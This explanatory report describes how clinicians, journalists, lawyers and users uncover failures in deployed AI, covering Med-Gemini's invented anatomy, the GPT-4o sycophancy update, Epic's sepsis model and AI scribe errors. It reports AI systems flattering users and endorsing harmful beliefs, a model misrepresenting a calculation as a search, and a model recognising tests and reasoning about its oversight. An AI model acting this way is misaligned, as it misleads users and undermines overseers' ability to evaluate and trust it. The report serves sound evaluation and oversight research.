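# How outside experts find failures in deployed AI

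## What outside discovery is and who takes part in it

Outside discovery occurs when someone finds a failure in an AI system without being employed by its developer or hired by it to look. The developer is the organisation that builds the system. The deployer puts it to use, as a hospital does when it installs software that reads scans. Developers also test their own systems or commission tests that they control, which is called internal evaluation. Internal evaluation misses some failures, and the people who then notice them are often clinicians, lawyers, journalists, hobbyists or ordinary users who were doing something else at the time.

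### The "basilar ganglia"

In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of AI models adapted for medicine, with a blog post and a preprint (a research paper released before journal review). One of the models writes reports on CT scans of the head. The preprint, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), showed one of these reports beside a radiologist's report on the same scan. The model's report listed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that died for lack of blood). The brain has no basilar ganglia. It has basal ganglia, a region that helps control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem. The blog post, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), highlighted this finding in green as something the radiologist had missed.

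Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also researches AI, looked at the paper because its authors were promoting it. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), he flagged the error to Google on LinkedIn and contacted the authors. Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without acknowledging the edit, and its employees told Moore that the word was a typo. After Moore publicly criticised the quiet edit, Google restored the model's original wording and added a caption saying that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. In a LinkedIn comment, Google called the error a misspelling. The preprint still contained the error when The Verge published its account in August 2025.

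The error appeared in launch material and a preprint, not in a patient's record, and Google was not selling the model. Google's explanation is plausible, since a model that learns from dictated reports will pick up their errors, but Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that he thought a hallucination (something the model invented) was much more likely than a typo. Even if the model did learn the error from reports, the error is still part of how the model behaves, and the first edit removed the evidence of it.

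Google had tested the model. A radiologist had graded its reports on 92 scans against the originals and noted haematomas and cysts that the model had invented. The wrong word still appeared in the example that Google chose to show.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

*Flaw* is the widest of the four terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any conditions or behaviours of an AI system that allow an undesirable effect or a breach of a stated or implied policy, whether or not harm has followed. "Basilar ganglia" qualifies because a policy against naming anatomy that does not exist is implied, even if nobody has written it down. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had earlier defined a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model. That definition gives developers some say over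 what counts as a flaw, because they usually write the statement of intent.

One wrong output may still be weak evidence of a flaw. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed email is therefore of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone could exploit. The security firm Skylight Cyber found one in a malware detector made by another company, Cylance. An attacker could change the detector's output by altering a malicious file. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates security reports, issued a note about the vulnerability, but it never received an entry in CVE, the standard catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. The categories used in security did not fit well with a model whose code worked as written.

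A *hazard* is a set of conditions that could lead to an incident, with or without an attacker. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, asked a chatbot whether a surgical team could place a return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade. (The electrode carries current back out of the body during electrosurgery.) The chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which would have put the patient at risk of burns (Periop Leader, 2026). ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* also mentions chatbots that invented body parts, as Med-Gemini did.

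An *incident* is a real event in which an AI system contributed to harm, loss or a breach of policy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts users' complaints that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that the Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages this behavior. The episode is therefore an incident because it breached policy, even without proof that a particular user came to harm.

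Sources define "incident" differently. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves the term for events that lead to actual harm, and uses "hazard" where harm could plausibly follow. Med-Gemini's error looks like a hazard under that definition. But the monitor's page on the case, *Google's Med-Gemini AI Hallucinates Nonexistent Brain Structure in Medical Paper*, labels it an incident, and the page's AI-generated justification identifies no injured patient.

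### First, second and third parties

In Dai and colleagues' scheme, a first-party evaluation comes from the developer. An example would be OpenAI collecting complaints about ChatGPT. A second-party evaluation comes from the deployer, such as a hospital that gathers its staff's reports on an AI scribe (software that writes up consultations). Third parties are everyone else, from a government agency to a lone user. Outside discovery includes both the hospital and the lone user, because neither works for the developer.

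Authors use the labels differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, counts a consultancy under contract to the developer as a second party. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues describe a convention under which an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to carry out an audit is a third party. One of their examples is the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human-rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Because Facebook hired that auditor, the auditor's findings were not outside discovery. Under the same convention, investigations that journalists, academics and non-profits undertake on their own initiative do not usually count as auditing, though Raji and colleagues credit such people with some of the most striking findings of algorithmic harm.

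How much control evaluators have matters more than whether their work is called independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can publish without undue influence from the developer or computing provider. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Taking part in an evaluation does not guarantee any of these conditions. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several countries' safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and no record shows that Kenya ran the models.

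Moore needed no such access. He read a public document and knew anatomy.

An audit measures performance against expected behaviour, so somebody has to state the expectation beforehand. In unplanned discovery, a person notices an odd output and only then works out which rule it breaks or which fact it contradicts. Shen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that ordinary users, whatever they know about the algorithm, find harmful behaviour this way that centrally organised audits can miss. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) makes the stronger claim that expert-led audits often fail to find serious problems that users detect soon after release. Shen and colleagues worked from cases already prominent on social media, which show that users catch things auditors miss but give little evidence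 of how often.

Insiders also come across problems by chance. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers remarked that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to its offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, which both looked good, and launched the update.

### What each group can see

Clinicians can check a system's output against the patient, which the developer cannot do. A doctor who gets an automated sepsis alert, for example, can walk to the bed and check. Clinicians are also domain experts, people whose professional knowledge lets them recognise a wrong output, and they often know the right answer before they ask. Judy Gichoya, a radiology professor at Emory University, showed a later Google model, MedGemma, an X-ray with a rib problem. The model identified the problem when her question included the patient's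 age and gender, but it described a normal adult chest when she asked only what the same image showed. Someone without her training would have had no reason to doubt the second answer.

Lawyers can use the courts to make a company answer and to demand documents that no user or reporter could obtain. The company has an incentive to attack every weak point in the claim. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on its articles without permission, it offered as evidence articles that the model had reproduced word for word. Cattell and colleagues note that the newspaper had money and reach that smaller injured parties often lack, so litigation exposes failures selectively.

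A journalist can gather accounts from people who have never met, press the company for a reply, and publish without its approval. The Verge asked Google why none of the Med-Gemini paper's more than 50 authors had caught the error, and reported that it got no direct answer. Much of the public record of AI failures depends on such reporting. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of incident records built from news articles, cautions that these records contain only what organisations choose to communicate and what courts, regulators and journalists make visible.

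Hobbyists and other users are numerous and varied. Longpre and colleagues point out that billions of people use general-purpose AI, often in settings that nobody considered during development. Some users run into failures in the course of their work, and others go looking for them. During the GPT-4o episode, people posted replies that endorsed a flat earth, as well as replies they had deliberately provoked with absurd prompts. This group can fail to draw attention to some problems because the most striking findings are the ones that spread. Dai and colleagues observe that flattery made for funny or alarming posts and affected nearly everybody, whereas a failure that affects a small share of users may never become a popular post.

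Some people affected by AI systems belong to none of these groups or cannot speak through them. Residents of a district where the police use a predictive tool are not its users, and the vendor has little reason to ask them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children. Each became known through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and the collection contains no child's own account.

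### From failure to record

Several things must happen for a finding to do any good. A failure occurs, and someone recognises it as a failure and reports it to a person who can act. The recipient triages the report, which means judging whether it is valid, how serious it is and who should handle it. The developer or deployer then changes the system, and someone records what happened so that others can learn from it.

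Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, went through the whole sequence in the spring of 2026. On March 26 the company shipped a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made the tool forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Some users complained through the tool's feedback command, and others posted reproducible examples online.

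Triage was the hard part because two other changes were degrading the tool for different users at different times, users' reports were at first hard to tell from the usual complaints, and neither staff use nor internal evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10 and then published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which explained the causes and credited users with making the fixes possible.

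Med-Gemini's error was handled less smoothly. Moore recognised it and reported it as well as LinkedIn and direct messages allowed. Google treated it as a typo and changed a web page but, as far as its public replies show, not the model. The public record came from a third party, the AI Incident Database, whose *Incident 1164* relies on a single news report published well over a year after the launch.

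Findings can drop out at any step, and the losses compound. As an illustration, if each of the five steps after a failure succeeded four times in five, only about a third of failures (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would get through all five. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes similar losses on the way into public databases, and sketches a case that never enters one. In it, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes, no single claimant can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

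Reporting is also a weak step because researchers who find flaws often do not know where to report them. If a company fixes a flaw without recording it, only that company's users benefit. This matters because the main goal of analysing incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), is to prevent future ones.

Reporting forms, payments for valid reports, legal protection for testers and shared databases are attempts to organise this chain. Examples of outsiders finding failures cannot show whether organising it makes AI systems safer than internal evaluation alone would. For that to be true, outsiders would have to find failures that the developer would have missed or found much later, their reports would have to lead to changes, and those changes would have to prevent harm that more internal testing could not have prevented at similar cost. Outside discovery also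 already happens without much organisation. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because the problem was obvious to many people, who complained in public. If organisation helps, the benefit is most likely to appear with failures that only a few people are in a position to notice.

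## Why internal tests miss failures that outsiders notice

A developer's tests can miss a failure because there are too few of them, because they do not resemble real use, or because nobody checking the results can recognize a wrong output. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, running ten times as many tests will not help a tester who cannot read brain scans recognize when an AI has misread one.

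### Too few tests

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the rate were any higher, the developer would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

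If 10,000 tests find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's April 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them made one request of the kind tested, anywhere from zero to 150,000 failures a week would be compatible with the clean result. Many test sets are smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day.

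The calculation also assumes that each test is drawn independently and at random from users' real requests. If a developer writes 100 prompts and has a model reword each one 100 times, it has 10,000 tests but perhaps little more than 100 independent ones. With 100 independent tests, the bound is 3%, a hundred times higher than with 10,000.

Even a proper random sample of requests only puts an upper bound on the average failure rate. An average of 3 in 10,000 could mean that every request has the same small chance of failing, or that one kind of request, making up about 1 in 3,300, always fails. In the second case, the developer would rarely see the failure, but the people who make that request, who might all be pharmacists asking about the same drug, would see it every time.

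Jones and colleagues measured how often a model produces a bad output when it answers the same query repeatedly. If that probability is pᵢ for query i, the chance of at least one failure across n queries is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), and they found that a few queries with high probabilities often account for most of it. They then fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small test set and extended it to larger sets. When they forecast the risk across 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This method lets developers estimate risk with fewer tests, but the test queries still have to resemble real ones.

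### Tests that do not resemble real use

Internal tests can miss failures because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. For an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a copy of GPT-5.2 to say which transcripts came from tests. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as evaluations, against 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

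The study's alternative is to simulate deployment. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. For types of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions from OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

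The simulation was less accurate at predicting how often each problem would occur. For GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which better engineering could reduce. Size also remains a limit, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

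A test can also go wrong by leaving out the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong in medical scenarios written by doctors. When the researchers gave the full scenarios to AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than a control group relying mostly on internet searches and their own knowledge. Many participants left out important symptoms, and the models sometimes misread what participants wrote. Neither exam questions on the same conditions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the problem. These models are old by now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but a test that gives a model the complete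 case cannot show whether they are.

### Testers who cannot recognise the error

Sometimes a test triggers the failure and the tester passes the output anyway, as seems to have happened with Med-Gemini's "basilar ganglia". Shayne Longpre, an MIT researcher, said in a 2025 talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, that general-purpose AI systems serve people in tens of languages and that a company's testing team probably lacks a fluent speaker of each. Outsiders include those speakers, as well as doctors and lawyers.

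Noticing a failure doesn't always take professional knowledge. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. The model described a different earthquake, then insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. Another user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The model wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user found out by running it. A tester reading that code beforehand could easily have approved it.

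Users often fail to recognise errors too. In the medical study, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%, so they had not learned from the conversation which suggestions to keep. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would recognise that the second answer was dangerous, but the participant might not.

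### The chance that anyone reports a flaw

Recognising a failure achieves little if the person keeps it to themselves. Let p be the chance that a single use produces the failure, r the chance that the user recognises it, s the chance that a user who recognises it reports it, and n the number of uses. If uses are independent, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p·r·s)ⁿ

Users' willingness to report failures can matter as much as how many people use the system. A flaw that appears once in 100,000 uses will cause, on average, ten failures in a million uses. If half of users would recognise the flaw, they will notice five of those failures. If one in a hundred of those users reports it, the developer has about a 5% chance of hearing about the flaw. If one in five does, the chance is about 63%. With only one in a hundred reporting, the system would need 20 million uses to reach the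 same chance.

A set of 10,000 realistic internal tests, checked by people who always recognise the failure, would have about a 10% chance of finding the same flaw. A million users are therefore much more useful than those tests if they report the failure one time in five, but less useful if they hardly ever report it.

These values are illustrative, and nobody has good general estimates of r and s. Both will vary a lot between people. A specialist may recognise nearly every instance of an error that everyone else accepts. A single report may not be enough to convince anybody. s is probably often low, because many finders don't know where to report. Longpre observes that those who do speak up tend to email a single company or post on social media.

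### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users involved all of these problems, and the company published an unusually detailed account of it. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this type of training, a model learns to produce replies that score highly on a weighted mix of signals. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

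The update then went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions about things like maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on the harm a malicious user could do, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy.
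- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version. Their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it.
- Experienced staff tried the model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some were uneasy, mainly about its tone and style.

OpenAI let the good numbers outweigh the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, suggests that the internal warning was more specific. According to its sources, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts are hard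 to reconcile. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified sycophancy as a problem before launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once, many of them in public posts. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model said the idea had potential. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

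Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It said it would sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

This was only partly a case of outsiders catching what internal evaluation missed. Some insiders had noticed that something was off, so OpenAI's failure lay partly in how it weighed their doubts. It had also left out an obvious test, one for sycophancy, which Anthropic had built an evaluation for in 2022. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests", although he also wondered what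 those tests would have shown.

The A/B test complicates the story further, because its participants were ordinary users and they preferred the flattering version. The launch changed both the number of users and what they could tell the company. They could now send complaints, which can include the reply and explain what is wrong with it, whereas a thumbs-up records only that someone was pleased.

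Restoring an earlier version after the public outcry also fixed less than it seemed to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. That March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received a stream of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't show that a particular version caused the crises. But Dai and colleagues point out that some of the delusions described on Reddit around the time of the April update had been developing for weeks, so the update cannot fully explain them.

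The episode is good evidence that outside complaints can force a decision when doubts inside the company have not, but weaker evidence that outsiders saw something no insider could have seen.

### How developers watch real use

When those emails arrived, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Developers now look for a wider range of problems, and they can see things that no single outsider can.

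*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that uses AI models to summarise conversations so that staff don't have to read them. A model first notes features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. The system then discards groups that involve too few accounts, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information. On 19,476 invented chats whose topics the researchers knew, the system recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing material to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so a person who read only one would have had nothing to report.

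Grouping conversations this way is poorly suited to finding rare failures. Discarding small groups protects privacy but can also remove evidence of those failures. Anthropic skips that step in safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

Sheahan describes an approach at OpenAI in which AI models look for conversations where the user's mood gets worse, then judge whether ChatGPT caused the change. Those conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Some of the failures the models found appeared to be imperceptible to users, which gives the approach an advantage over waiting for reports. But because it starts with unhappy users, it will tend to miss failures that please people.

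*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the potentially harmful ones received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of those users still believed the theories when the conversation ended. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they would miss anyone who later regretted a decision but didn't say so in the same chat.

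*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) concludes that developers have a duty to monitor for gradual harms, since users may be unable to recognise them. It adds that independent reviewers should check a developer's claims about what monitoring is feasible, because a company could choose a design that makes such harms undetectable and cite privacy as the reason. But privacy can also be a real constraint. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect psychological risk factors in chatbots' replies, warns that a detection is not evidence that any particular user was harmed. Reading the conversation might help to determine whether the user was harmed, but privacy may rule that out.

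Outsiders can attempt a rougher version of this work without a company's logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. About 64% of the time, it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, which is better than chance but much less accurate than the predictions made with OpenAI's own data.

The published studies also leave out much workplace use. The Clio results exclude business customers, although Anthropic runs Clio on some traffic from other companies' software for safety investigations. OpenAI's main simulations left out its Enterprise product, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. Use by a hospital or law firm would often fall into one of these categories, and a scan or contract would often arrive as an attachment. Even a complete log will show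 nothing unusual if a clinician later finds that an answer was wrong and never returns to the chat.

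## What clinicians find

Hospital staff can compare an AI system's output with the records of thousands of patients. They also notice individual errors while they work and treat people harmed by an AI's bad advice.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

One in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is often hard to recognise while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for a large share of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to predict it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, using data such as test results and medication. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

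Epic reported an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who doesn't (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

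An external validation measures a model's accuracy on data from places or people that its developer did not use to build it. In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the sepsis cases it flagged were patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

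Staff who answer alerts also need to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the condition. At Michigan it was 12%. The number of alerts per true case is 1 divided by the predictive value, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. This value depends on how common the condition is:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

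Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. At Michigan, sensitivity was 0.33, specificity was 0.83, and 6.6% of patients had sepsis, so 12% of alerts were correct. If only 2% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that less than 4% of alerts were correct, or about 26 alerts for each case detected.

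Singh attributed the gap between the two AUCs to Epic's definition of sepsis. As he explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis, so it is little help with the cases they miss. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he didn't think its analysis was wrong.

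Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. But a higher threshold catches fewer cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. Changing the threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A better argument for Epic is that the model flagged 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, although they accounted for only one in 38 of the hospital stays it flagged.

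Later studies suggested that the model was partly picking up doctors' own suspicions. Another Michigan team examined about 77,000 adults whom the model had already scored during normal care, so the researchers only had to retrieve the data, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model was 87% accurate when the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two Houston emergency departments, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came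 after the sepsis had begun.

Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the model, covering 11 sites, and got an AUC of 0.65. AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Outside measurement can also support a developer's figures. The pooled AUC for Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, was 0.79, compared with Epic's figure of 0.80.

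### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have prompted the project, though it may have influenced it. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it using their own patients' data.

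Wong and Singh then helped test the replacement in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model first. The new version outperformed the old one at every site on every measure. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

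| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value | Flagged encounters per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 4 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 5 |

MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth (1.8% of the encounters analysed, compared with 6.4% at Oregon). A hospital also cannot simply copy another's alert threshold, because a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three hospitals.

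The results leave out some patients the model could not help. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting those cases as missed would lower the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

When a model is already in use, its alerts can also affect the diagnoses used to test it. The study's definition of sepsis required a doctor to order both a culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders, which would make it more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, which suggests that this effect was small. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

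By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the improved version and more than 100 were still on the old one, according to figures Epic gave the researchers. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes Epic's response that the pooled results from Patel and colleagues came largely from first-generation models. That is a fair point about the new version, but the results remain relevant to hospitals that still use the first one.

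### Counting patients or counting predictions

The same model can look excellent or poor depending on what researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of the sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital network near Boston. The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence treatment.

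The researchers first counted each stay once. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else the highest score from the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and a predictive value of 14.5%, or about 7 alerts per true case.

They then checked the predictions hour by hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and seeing whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The AUC dropped to 0.62 and the predictive value to 4%, or 25 alerts per true case.

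Suppose the model raises false alarms about a patient on Monday and Tuesday, then correctly warns of sepsis on Friday. The first method discards the earlier alarms and records one success, while the second counts those alarms as errors. The model also scores better under the first method because patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, which leaves less time for false alarms.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for a while to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They think early false alarms were suppressing later, useful alerts.

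Counting by stay makes sense if an alert puts a patient on a watchlist, but a doctor interrupted by every alert needs the figures for individual predictions. The drop at Tufts may be larger than elsewhere because the hospitals used the untuned model. Using somewhat different methods, Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

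This kind of work can reveal failures that no individual doctor would notice. A doctor who treats a patient for sepsis has no particular reason to ask why the software didn't send an alert. But a hospital needs analysts and access to the software's scores to find these failures, and Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them.

### Errors in consultation notes

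Doctors can spot some errors without any data analysis. For example, a doctor who reads an AI scribe's note can compare it with what they heard during the visit.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system submitted through the app of Abridge, an AI scribe, between June 2024 and October 2025. Software sorted the comments by topic, and the researchers set aside 77 that were unrelated to safety. Of the other 390, the largest group (72) concerned medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering a drug. Other comments described notes that listed conditions the patient didn't have, confused the patient's history with a caregiver's, or left out a discussion of the risks of surgery.

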